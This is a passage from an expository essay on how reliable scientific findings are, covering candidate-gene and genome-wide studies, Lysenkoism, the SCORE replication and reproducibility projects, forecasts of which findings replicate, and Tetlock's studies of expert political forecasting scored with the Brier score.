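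Border and colleagues used far more data, from 177,950 people in UK Biobank, a British health study, and 443,264 in an international consortium. They picked the 18 genes studied most often for depression, each in at least ten papers, and registered their analysis plan in advance. For 16 of the genes, they tested the most-studied variant against eight measures of depression. They divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 16, which is lenient because it doesn't correct for testing eight measures.

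Only one variant, in the gene COMT, passed this threshold, and only on one of the eight measures. Each copy of one version of it was associated with a 1.7% lower symptom score. With up to 128 tests, at least one would pass by chance about a third of the time if the tests were independent. No variant had a significantly different effect in people who had experienced trauma or poverty. As a group, the 18 genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, may be a real exception, because it was clearly associated with diagnosis in the consortium's data, though not in UK Biobank.

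Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression and stress too crudely. Border and colleagues tested this by simulating data in which half of the diagnoses and half of the reports of trauma were random. Even then, a sample as large as theirs would almost certainly reveal an effect that a study of 1,000 people had a 50% chance of detecting. In their real data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about 65%, so the measures could detect a known cause. UK Biobank had not measured the short and long versions directly, which is a weakness, so the team inferred them from nearby DNA. The inference was about 92% accurate or better, which is too accurate to hide a large effect.

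Matthew Keller, the senior author, however, told the University of Colorado Boulder for *Do depression genes exist* (2019) that depression is heritable, but through very many variants with tiny effects.

The claim about stress persisted anyway. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk* (2022) pooled 22 studies and reported an odds ratio of 1.14. The effect came from chronic stress (1.43), not acute stress (1.01), which added yet another condition to the claim. A 2026 review, *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, found candidate gene studies of whether exercise protects some people from depression more than others. It calls such effects biologically plausible but statistically unlikely to be reliable.

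### Genes for intelligence

*Most Reported Genetic Associations with General Intelligence Are Probably False Positives* (Chabris, Hebert and colleagues, 2011) ran a similar check on 12 genetic variants that earlier papers had linked to intelligence. The samples were 5,571 people from Wisconsin, 1,759 from Framingham in Massachusetts and 2,441 Swedish twins. Two of the samples lacked data for some variants, which left 32 tests.

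Between 10 and 15 of the tests should have been significant if each genetic difference explained a tenth of one percent of the variation in scores, a very small effect, and one or two if none had any effect. Chabris and colleagues found one significant result, in the Framingham sample, and the association ran in the opposite direction in the Swedish sample. Their data were good enough to reproduce two well-established findings, that one version of the APOE gene is associated with Alzheimer's disease and that a variant in the FTO gene is associated with body weight.

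APOE was also one of the 12 candidates for intelligence, and its association may be real. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* states that the APOE version that raises the risk of Alzheimer's is reliably associated with slightly lower mental ability in old age. Chabris and colleagues could test APOE only in the Wisconsin sample, where people had taken the intelligence test in eleventh grade, so their finding no effect does not contradict an association in old age.

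Chabris and colleagues did not accuse earlier researchers of designing or running their studies badly. Large effects had seemed plausible, and reading DNA had cost far too much for big samples. Feedback from reality was weak because nobody could yet afford a strong test, so a general preference for positive results was enough to fill the literature with errors.

### Testing the whole genome

In a genome-wide association study (GWAS), researchers test places across the whole genome instead of guessing which gene matters. A chip reads hundreds of thousands of places where people commonly differ by a single letter of DNA, and software infers millions more from which letters tend to be inherited together. At each place, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a particular letter, and the researchers test whether the trait tends to rise or fall with the number of copies, after allowing for age, sex and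 ancestry.

With a threshold of 0.05, a million independent tests would produce about 50,000 false positives. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million to get a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸. If no variant has any effect, this keeps the chance of one or more false positives in the whole study to at most about 5%.

The figure of a million is lower than the number of variants because people inherit neighbouring variants together, so tests on them partly repeat each other. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* explains the estimate. In people of European descent, testing all the common variants in a stretch of 500,000 letters is equivalent to about 150 independent tests. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6,000 such stretches, which makes about 900,000 tests. Other data can justify a different threshold. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in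 African American Youth* counted 431,896 independent tests and used a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

Such a strict threshold requires about five times as many people for the same statistical power. To detect the depression variant that raises the odds by 4.4%, researchers would need about 172,000 people instead of 34,100. Few teams could recruit that many, so they formed consortia and pooled their data. They also began routinely testing their findings in a second sample before publishing. Geneticists changed their standards of evidence and their sample sizes at the same time, so we can't tell exactly how much each change helped.

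### How often the new findings replicate

Replication rates improved greatly. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* examined 181 attempts to replicate genetic associations with disease in people of European descent. Of these, 155 (86%) succeeded, compared with about nine expected by chance. Of the 168 attempts with enough information to calculate statistical power, 147 succeeded, compared with the 149 predicted by the calculation.

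*Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) found a lower replication rate for traits that vary by degree, such as height. Only 793 of 1,652 associations in 100 papers replicated (48%), although the original effect sizes implied that 91% should have. Luck had exaggerated those effect sizes, as in the tutoring example. After correcting for this "winner's curse", Palmer and Pe'er expected 54% to replicate. In the 39 papers that reported sample sizes accurately and used people of similar ancestry in the original and replication samples, they expected 458 of 707 associations to replicate, and 457 did.

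A failed replication therefore often means that the second sample was too small. Palmer and Pe'er could use only 100 of the 332 papers they found, mostly because the others gave too little information. The original teams had also run the replications themselves. Still, agreement this close would be very unlikely if a large share of the associations were false.

Intelligence research followed the same pattern. In 2011, the first GWAS of intelligence with more than 3,000 people found no significant variants. According to *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (2026), the largest GWAS of intelligence so far, with 269,867 people, found 205 regions of the genome associated with it. Common variants accounted for about 19% of the differences in scores in that study, while twin and sibling studies estimate the total genetic contribution at 60–80%.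 Larger samples have given geneticists many findings that replicate, but these don't yet explain all of the genetic contribution estimated from families.

This history is some of the best evidence that weak feedback lets errors last. Researchers kept studying the same traits in the same species, and their findings became much more reliable when their tests became stronger.

### When a larger sample makes an error worse

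Suppose northern Europeans are on average 2 cm taller than southern Europeans because of their diet. Suppose also that 60% of northerners and 40% of southerners carry a variant that has no effect on height. In a study with equal numbers from each region, 60% of carriers are northerners, compared with 40% of non-carriers. Carriers are therefore 0.4 cm taller on average than non-carriers.

Geneticists call this problem population stratification. Like a systematic error in physics, it doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With 250,000 people, the random error in the comparison would be only about 0.03 cm, so the false difference of 0.4 cm would be highly statistically significant. Researchers usually correct for stratification by estimating each person's ancestry from their DNA and comparing people with similar ancestry, but the correction is imperfect.

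From 2012 several teams reported that variants linked to greater height were more common in northern than in southern Europe, by more than chance would explain. They concluded that natural selection had favoured taller people in the north. Most of the teams relied on effect estimates from the GIANT consortium, which by 2014 had combined 79 studies with 253,288 people. The teams added up these effects across many variants to get a genetic height score for each population. Because the consortium had not fully corrected for ancestry, it slightly overestimated the effects of variants that were common in the north. Each error was tiny, but the errors were all in the same direction, so they accumulated in the scores.

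Two teams checked the claim in UK Biobank, where most people have similar ancestry. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found that the evidence for selection was much weaker or absent. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) repeated a test of whether variants that increase height had recently become more common in Britain. The correlation that suggested selection was 0.078 (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁵) with GIANT's estimates, but about 0.009 and not significant with UK Biobank's. Some of Sohail's co-authors had worked on the earlier studies.

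The original claim had seemed unusually safe because another team had confirmed it in about 17,500 pairs of siblings. Brothers and sisters have the same ancestry, so comparing them should remove stratification. But a software bug had left ancestry effects in the sibling data the team released. The team confirmed the bug in November 2018, while Berg and colleagues were revising their paper. The corrected sibling data showed no consistent sign of selection. Researchers had accepted what Ioannidis would call a perpetuated fallacy, in which a replication repeats the original bias.

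The GIANT consortium's main findings held up. Its estimates for individual variants agreed closely with UK Biobank's, and Berg and colleagues think that the vast majority of its signal is real. Selection may well have favoured taller people, and some evidence for this remains, but it is much weaker than it first looked. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (2022) reported a correlation of 0.012 in a newer set of sibling data, with a range of 0.003 to 0.020. In *Why structure matters*, a commentary on the two 2019 papers, Barton, Hermisson and Nordborg (2019) urged great care with claims about human differences that rest on GWAS data.

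### Comparing children with their parents

Geneticists increasingly use families to avoid this problem. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene at random, so comparing children whose parents have the same variants is much like running a randomized trial. *Family-based genome-wide association study designs for increased power and robustness* (2025) distinguishes a variant's direct effect on the person who carries it from indirect effects through relatives. For example, a variant that leads parents to stay in school longer might improve their children's marks even if the children don't inherit it. Parents may also choose partners similar to themselves, which creates correlations between biologically unrelated variants. According to *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (2025), the usual corrections for ancestry often leave some of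 this bias.

*Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* (Corfield, Shadrin and colleagues, 2026) used DNA from 44,017 complete sets of mother, father and child in a Norwegian study. Allowing for the parents' DNA reduced the estimated effects of variants that earlier studies had linked to each trait by 11% for height, 16% for depressive symptoms, 23% for school achievement and 29% for sleep duration.

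The number of significant variants fell much further, from 98 to 5 for height and from 26 to 1 for school achievement. The other 93 associations with height may still be real, because allowing for the parents raised the random error by about 38%. A variant therefore had to be far past the threshold in the ordinary analysis to stay significant in the family one. Geneticists now have a better test for this kind of error, but they have DNA from far fewer families than unrelated people.

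### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

In the 1920s, Soviet geneticists were among the best in the world. Nikolai Vavilov travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for breeding better crops. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) describes how the state had banned genetics by 1948.

Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, proposed chilling the seeds of winter cereals and sowing them in spring, a technique called vernalization. He said that it would greatly increase harvests and that plants would pass the resulting changes to their offspring. Researchers in three countries had already studied vernalization without seeing higher yields, and in 1929 Soviet experts advised thorough tests before farms adopted it widely. But Stalin's forced collectivization had damaged agriculture, and officials wanted quick results. In 1931 the government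 ordered farms to use the method immediately.

By 1935 farms had found that vernalization took too much labour to be practical and could even reduce the number of seeds that sprouted. Lysenko blamed enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin. From 1936 to 1938 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the agricultural academy on false charges. Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. He and his ally Isai Prezent complained to the prime minister about Vavilov. The authorities arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943.

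After another famine, Lysenko promised Stalin 15,000 kg of grain per hectare from a branching variety of wheat. Ordinary wheat then yielded 700–800 kg, and earlier attempts to grow branching wheat on farms had failed. Other biologists kept criticizing Lysenko in public until August 1948, when he opened a week-long session of the academy with a speech that Stalin had reviewed. Lysenko denied that any "substance of heredity" existed. Only 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. At the end, Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report, and three of the eight immediately recanted. Joseph Rapoport was the only one who never recanted, and the party expelled him.

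Ministries then dismissed or demoted several thousand people. Officials destroyed textbooks and laboratory strains. At least three biologists killed themselves.

Soviet biologists had much stronger feedback than depression researchers had in 2003. Farmers could see within a season whether chilled seed sprouted, and geneticists knew why Lysenko's theory was wrong. But the state punished people who tried to correct the error, which went far beyond the favouritism in Akerlof and Michaillat's model. Powerful people also wanted the theory to be true. Stalin already believed that organisms inherit characteristics their parents acquired, and he needed someone to blame for hunger. So strong feedback does not protect a field if its members cannot safely report what they find. But the case is too extreme to show how much ordinary career pressure distorts research in a free country.

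Feedback still influenced what some people did, even when it didn't change what they said. Pavel Luk'ianenko had bred a high-yielding, disease-resistant wheat by genetic methods, but told the 1948 session that he had followed Lysenko's school. Party ideologists planned a similar session to condemn relativity and quantum physics, and dropped it only because the government, which could survive bad harvests, was not willing to risk the nuclear research behind its atomic bomb.

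Soviet genetics began to recover after Stalin's death in 1953, when censorship eased. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leading physicists and the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter asking the party to end Lysenko's control of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy but remained an adviser to the new leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Geneticists resumed work in laboratories they set up inside physics institutes. Genetics returned fully to schools and universities only after Khrushchev's fall in 1964, and people who investigated the 1948 session risked punishment until the mid-1980s. In 2014, with support from a programme of the Russian Ministry of Culture, one of Lysenko's former students published a book that praised him as a great scientist who had saved the country from famine.

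## Replication experiments in the social sciences

Geneticists could check old claims about depression against large collections of DNA, but social scientists often have to repeat a study to check its published claims. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, reported its attempts to repeat 100 psychology studies. According to The New York Times (2026), the results matched the originals only 39% of the time.

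A larger project has since covered other social sciences as well. In 2019 the US defence research agency DARPA began funding SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which looked for quick ways to judge whether published claims are reliable. To test those methods, its members needed to know which claims were reliable, so they repeated many of the studies. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) published the results in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*.

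### How SCORE chose and repeated the studies

The project took a random sample of 3,900 papers from 62 well-known journals, balanced by journal and year from 2009 to 2018. Coders picked a statistically significant result from each paper, and the organizers made 1,500 of the papers eligible for replication. Research teams then took on papers they had the skills, time and money to replicate, so the final sample was not random. They started work on 198 papers and finished 164, from 54 journals. They tested one claim from most papers and several from others, for a total of 274 claims.

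Each team wrote a plan for its study, using the original materials where it could get them. An independent editor sent the plan to reviewers, including an original author if one agreed to take part. The team registered the approved plan before starting work. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used.

The teams did not have to copy every detail. Tyner and colleagues imagine repeating a 2009 study of American politics that used President Obama as an example. A team working years later could use Obama again, or the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which of Obama's features mattered to the original claim, so every replication needs its own auxiliary hypotheses.

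### How many claims held up

By the most common criterion, a replication succeeds if its result is statistically significant and has the same pattern as the original. By this criterion, 49.3% of the papers replicated (95% range: 43.8% to 54.7%), with each paper weighted equally regardless of how many of its claims the teams tested. Of the individual claims, 55.1% replicated.

For about 40% of papers, the new data showed no significant effect, and for nearly 10% they showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. If none of the 164 effects existed, chance alone would produce about four significant reversals. The teams found 16, so some relationships probably ran the other way in the new data, unless the teams underestimated their random errors.

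The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so this share fell from about 6% to 1%. The replication found a smaller effect for 80% of the papers where Tyner and colleagues could make the comparison.

### Why the criteria disagree

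Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria for success, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. To illustrate why the rates differ, the table applies seven of the criteria to a hypothetical pair of studies, using standard approximations. The original study of 206 people found a correlation of 0.25, and the replication with 545 people found 0.10. These are the median figures in SCORE.

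| The replication succeeds if | Does the example succeed? | Share of SCORE papers that did |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies pooled together give a significant result | Yes | 75% |
| Its effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | Yes | 69% |
| Its effect is within the range we would expect from the original, given random error in both studies | Yes, barely | 51% |
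| Its result is significant, with the same pattern as the original | Yes | 49% |
| Its effect is within the original study's 95% range | No, barely | 39% |
| Its data favour an effect over no effect by more than 10 to 1 | No | 35% |
| The original effect is within the replication's 95% range | No | 29% |

Pooling gives the highest rate because the original result, which was always positive, counts as evidence for itself. If the replication in the example had found a correlation of only 0.01, the pooled result would still be significant. Pooling is therefore misleading wherever journals prefer positive results.

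The last criterion treats the original estimate as exact, so a replication can fail even if it finds a clear effect in the same direction, or a larger effect than the original. It can also pass because its own estimate is imprecise. With only 50 people and a correlation of 0.10, the replication's 95% range would run from about −0.18 to 0.37. That range includes the original estimate of 0.25, so the replication would count as a success even though it could not show whether the relationship was positive.

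The best criterion depends on what someone needs to know. An education official who wants to know whether tutoring helps at all can use the significance criterion, but one deciding whether tutoring is worth its cost needs to compare effect sizes.

### Whether some social sciences are more reliable

The table gives Tyner and colleagues' results by field. Papers with several claims can count as partial successes.

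| Field | Papers that replicated | Rate | Median correlation, original | Median correlation, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 8.2 of 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 7.8 of 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Sociology | 9.2 of 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Psychology | 28.4 of 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Business | 17.0 of 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 10.2 of 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |

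Chance could easily produce differences this large (p = 0.76). The 95% range is roughly 37% to 89% for education, which had 13 papers, and about 23% to 62% for economics. Researchers would need about 90 papers from each field to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 43% and 63%. SCORE therefore provides no good reason to rank the social sciences by reliability, but it does not show that they are equally reliable either.

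Social Science Space's *Using Prediction Markets to Forecast Replication Across Fields* (2020) describes a study in which Michael Gordon and colleagues collected researchers' forecasts of SCORE's results. On average, the forecasters expected economics to have the highest replication rate, at 58%, and psychology and education the lowest, at 42%. Economics actually had the lowest rate and education the highest, though with so few papers this reversal could also be chance.

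Studies with newly collected data, which include psychologists' experiments, replicated 48% of the time, and analyses of existing data replicated 51% of the time. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data. Spescha's argument that experimenters can test more of their assumptions suggests that the studies with new data should have replicated more often. These results are weak evidence against Spescha, because a second set of data may contain the same misleading pattern as the first. For example, if wealthier parents buy more books and also pay for tutors, two surveys will both show that children with more books get better marks, even if the books make no difference.

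### Replications in cancer biology

Nosek also worked with cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments on animals and human cells. Fewer than half of the results held up, according to The New York Times. The team had planned to repeat 193 experiments but had to drop most of them, partly because the published papers did not describe the methods in enough detail. The team reported in 2021 that when the original result was positive, the median effect in the repeated experiments was 85% smaller.

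Experiments on cells in cancer biology also fail to replicate, although cells are not affected by political views or a wish to please the experimenter. The special difficulty of studying people therefore cannot fully explain failed replications. Researchers in both cancer biology and social science prefer positive results and often use small samples. But the team that tried to replicate the cancer studies chose prominent papers, not a random sample, so we cannot conclude that the two fields are equally unreliable. Cancer is also very complicated, so the difficulty of the subject may still explain part of the problem in both fields.

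### What a failed replication shows

A replication may fail because the original claim was false. It may also fail because the second team did poor work or had bad luck, because the setting had changed, or because the original result overstated a real effect by chance.

SCORE's teams took precautions against poor work, including review in advance and a check of each finished report. Their samples were large enough that the median power to detect an effect of the original size was 99.6%, and the average was about 93%. If every original estimate had been accurate, about 93% of the papers should have replicated, so bad luck cannot explain a replication rate of 49%.

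A replication with 545 people would almost certainly detect a correlation of 0.25, but would have only about a 65% chance of detecting one of 0.10. A failed replication in SCORE is therefore good evidence that the published effect was too large, but weaker evidence that there was no effect.

People who dispute a failed replication often argue that it tested a different claim, because the participants, place or time had changed. Tyner and colleagues accept that this can happen even when the original authors have approved the plan, and the 16 reversed results suggest that it sometimes does. But changes of setting should strengthen some effects and weaken others, and four-fifths of the effects were weaker. Defenders could reply that the original researchers had picked settings where the effect was unusually strong, but then the claim would apply to fewer people and places than readers would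 assume. If effects faded as society changed, older papers should have replicated less often, but the year of publication made no significant difference to the success rate.

Selecting positive results would make effects shrink in replications even if nobody had made a mistake, because luck inflates many significant results, as in the tutoring example. SCORE tested only positive results, so its teams should have expected some decline. To see how much this choice mattered, they recorded every result in 200 papers and found that 2,747 of 3,066, or 90%, were significant, so choosing positive results excluded few published ones. Most of the selection probably happened earlier, when researchers decided what to write up and journals decided what to print. That may excuse the original researchers, but people who rely on the published figures will still expect effects that are too large.

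In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) used earlier replication projects to calculate how likely a significant result is to be significant again in a new study of the same size. In experimental economics, the chance is about 25% for a result with a p-value of 0.05 and 40% for one with a p-value of 0.01. They attribute these low rates to low statistical power in the original studies. Publication bias affects how many results with a given p-value are published, but in their model it does not change how likely each of those results is to replicate.

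They also calculated how much people should change their minds after a replication. For a result in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05, the probability that the true effect is close to zero is 16% before any replication. A successful replication of the same size lowers it to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. SCORE's replications were usually larger than the original studies, so a failed one should raise the probability by more.

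A replication rate near one half therefore does not mean that half of the original claims were false. Only about half of the genetic associations that Palmer and Pe'er examined replicated, though most were probably real. Social scientists accept much weaker evidence than geneticists do, so a larger share of their claims may be false, but we cannot determine that share from SCORE.

Successful replications can also mislead. Tyner and colleagues point out that the original study and its replication may share a faulty measure or a hidden cause, as happened when data from siblings seemed to confirm that natural selection had favoured taller Europeans.

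In *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, the psychologist Mark Rubin objects to calling SCORE's replication rate low, arguing that nobody knows what the best rate would be. Researchers could make nearly everything replicate by studying only what they already understand. In six forecasting studies, people expected about 63% of findings to replicate, and about 50% did. Rubin thinks this gap may be too small to justify talk of a crisis and suggests that people should lower their expectations.

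Rubin is right that a field exploring new ideas should produce some failures. But the forecasters may already have known that many findings fail, and an overall forecast can be nearly right even if people trust the wrong findings. The published effect sizes are another benchmark, and the effects in the replications were far smaller. Tyner and colleagues partly agree with Rubin, writing that the problem is "not unreplicability per se, it is overconfidence".

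### Checking the original calculations

A claim may also be wrong because of a calculation error, which other researchers can look for by running the same analysis on the same data. *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports an attempt to do this for 600 papers as part of SCORE. The researchers searched for each paper's data and asked its authors when they could not find them, but obtained data for only 24% of the papers.

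Miske and colleagues could test 143 papers, including some for which they rebuilt the data from public sources. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the numbers matched exactly for 54% of the papers and at least approximately (within 15% of the original figures, or within 0.05 for p-values) for 74%. When the authors had shared both data and code, 77% matched exactly, compared with only 11% when the team had to rebuild the data. Many of these mismatches may come from steps that the papers never described, so they do not show that the original calculations were wrong.

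Fields differed much more in this study than in the replications. Authors' data were available for about 54% of papers in political science and 39% in economics, but only 3% in education. In 2018, 78% of the economics and political science journals in the sample required authors to share data or code, or checked the results themselves, compared with 7% of the other journals. By mid-2025 these shares had risen to 94% and 43%. Papers in journals with such rules were more likely to reproduce, though Miske and colleagues did not test whether the rules were the cause. If the rules help, the strength of feedback from reality depends on journals' requirements as well as on the subject.

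Sharing data makes some errors easier to find, but it cannot reveal that a result was due to luck. This may be why economics did well on reproducibility but not on replication. Even a correctly calculated result can depend heavily on the analyst's choices, which SCORE examined separately in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026).

Language models can now do some of this checking. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test on 180 published studies. The models produced a usable estimate for 169 of them and reached the original conclusion in 80% of those, but their effect sizes closely matched the originals in only 24%. On studies that people had also reanalysed, the models reached the original conclusion 95% of the time and the people 83%. These figures do not show that the models were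 better analysts, because the original conclusions may be wrong.

### Predicting which claims will replicate

SCORE originally aimed to judge claims without repeating the studies. In one project, Replication Markets, people traded contracts linked to the outcomes of replications, and the organizers treated the price as a probability. In another, repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim and gave estimates, which the organizers combined. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) checked both against 37 replications. Depending on how the forecasts were combined, the markets were right 68% to 76% of the time and the groups 59% to 78%, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

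If people can often predict which findings will fail to replicate, some of those findings must have looked doubtful to experts. Weak feedback from reality would then only partly explain why such findings survive, because journals published them and colleagues accepted them anyway. But the forecasters had to judge only whether a claim would replicate, and some had a financial incentive to be right. Journal referees also consider whether a result is new and interesting.

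Predicting whether a study will replicate may not require much expertise. Vu and Faridani predicted the outcomes of earlier replication projects from the original p-values alone, with a smaller average error than prediction markets. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) concluded that repeating a study is much more informative than forecasting its outcome.

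In SCORE, machines were worse than people at predicting which claims would replicate. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of three AI systems could distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026), people traded alongside software agents. These mixed markets usually did at least as well as the agents alone, except in marketing and education. However, the test included only five claims from each field.

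In 2025 the Center for Open Science, which Nosek directs, started a public competition to improve machine forecasts of whether claims will replicate. The competition used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who knows nothing about the claims can score 0.25 by giving each one a 50% chance.

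The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that none of the ten teams beat a score of 0.25 in the first round. In the second round, when teams could train on the first round's answers, all 15 beat it. Of the claims that the models rated in the top fifth, 78% replicated, compared with 33% in the bottom fifth. These figures overstate the models' performance because they use only each team's best entry.

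The third round tested the models on 41 claims about health behaviour from a different project, and only 8 of the 15 teams scored below 0.25. The models still ranked the claims fairly well. Of the fifth they rated highest, 61% replicated, compared with 29% of the fifth they rated lowest. But they were too confident about the claims they rated highest. Before that round, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* had set consistent scores below 0.20 as the standard automated prediction must meet to become a practical way of evaluating research.

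## Scored predictions about human affairs

The Brier score, which the Center for Open Science used to judge forecasts of replications, comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau explained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to check their forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale. Researchers have since used his score to compare political experts with simple statistical rules.

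### How a forecast is scored

The Brier score averages the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose two analysts forecast which of ten governments will fall within a year, and two governments do. The cautious analyst gave every government a 20% chance. Each of the two that fell adds 0.64 and each of the eight survivors adds 0.04, so the average is 0.16. The bolder analyst gave 70% to three governments, including the two that fell, and 10% to the other seven. That average is (2 × 0.09 + 0.49 + 7 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.074.

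The cautious analyst was perfectly calibrated, because 20% of the governments they gave a 20% chance of falling did fall. But unlike the bolder analyst, they could not tell a shaky government from a safe one.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. An analyst who believes that a government has a 70% chance of falling expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from saying so. Saying 100% to sound decisive worsens the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% to stay safe worsens it to 0.25.

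A low score alone doesn't show skill, since anyone can get one by predicting that rare events won't happen. Researchers therefore check whether forecasters beat simple rules, such as "nothing will change", on the same questions.

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years testing political experts. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and promised them anonymity. He asked them for forecasts on subjects inside and outside their own fields, usually looking one to five years ahead. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong's *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (2007).

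The experts did hardly any better than well-informed people outside their fields. In the online magazine Cato Unbound, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that predicted more of the same.

Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one favourite theory, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better and learned more from surprises. Tetlock used the experts' earlier probabilities to calculate how much a surprising outcome should have changed their minds. Foxes changed their minds by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by about 19%, according to Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*. If a surprise should have lowered someone's confidence from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have gone down to about 62% and a typical hedgehog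 to about 74%.

Forecasters whose predictions failed often said the event had almost happened or would still happen later. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) add in *Forecasting Tournaments* that vague predictions are even easier to defend, because "this might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or 90%.

Tetlock thinks that hedgehogs do well in the media despite their poor forecasts because a confident person with one big idea makes better television than someone who sees several sides. If so, social feedback rewards some forecasters for the habits that make them inaccurate. Tschoegl, who had worked as an economic forecaster for a bank in Tokyo, has a more charitable explanation. His clients wanted to know the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one, so it made sense for them to consult an optimistic hedgehog and a pessimistic one along with several foxes.

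Tetlock's experts had probably not reached the limit of what anyone can predict. From 2011 to 2013 a US intelligence research agency ran a contest with more than 200 questions on topics such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. The project randomly assigned its forecasters to different conditions and found that training improved accuracy by about 10%, as did working in teams or prediction markets. A better statistical method of combining forecasts improved accuracy by another 35%. Each year the project put the best 2% of forecasters into elite teams. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the next year, as it would have if they had only been lucky. But the contest lasted only a few years, so it could not test long-range forecasts.

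Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, checked some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 against what had happened by 2022. Specialists in nuclear weapons predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers better than other forecasters did, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). Over 10 and 25 years, the nuclear specialists also easily beat a rule that predicted no change. Specialists in border disputes did not predict which borders would change any better than other forecasters did (0.097 against 0.092). The evidence is thin because there were only 4 nuclear specialists in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status.

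### Social scientists in the first year of the pandemic

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested how well researchers could forecast trends that social scientists study. In spring 2020, 86 teams received monthly US data going back to January 2017. Each team could forecast up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization, support for each party, and racial and gender bias, for every month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the autumn the organizers supplied newer data, and 120 teams forecast the last six of those months.

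The organizers compared the teams' forecasts with those from three simple rules. One used the historical average, another extended a straight-line trend, and a third, known as a random walk, started from the latest figure and added random changes like those in the past. In the first tournament, 802 members of the public also made forecasts from the same data.

| | First tournament (12 months) | Second tournament (6 months) |
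|---|---|---|
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat each of the three rules | 1 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat the rules' average performance | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Measures on which scientists clearly beat the public | 4 of 12 | No comparison |

Beating all three rules is a demanding test, because nobody could know in advance which would do best. The pandemic also made the year unusually hard to forecast, though this affected the rules too. Still, the scientists' errors on political polarization in the second tournament were about twice those of the straight-line rule.

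About half the teams relied on theory or intuition without modelling the past data, and in the first tournament their forecasts were no better than the public's. Teams did better if they used the data, kept their statistical models simple, or included someone who had published on the topic or entered a forecasting contest before. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

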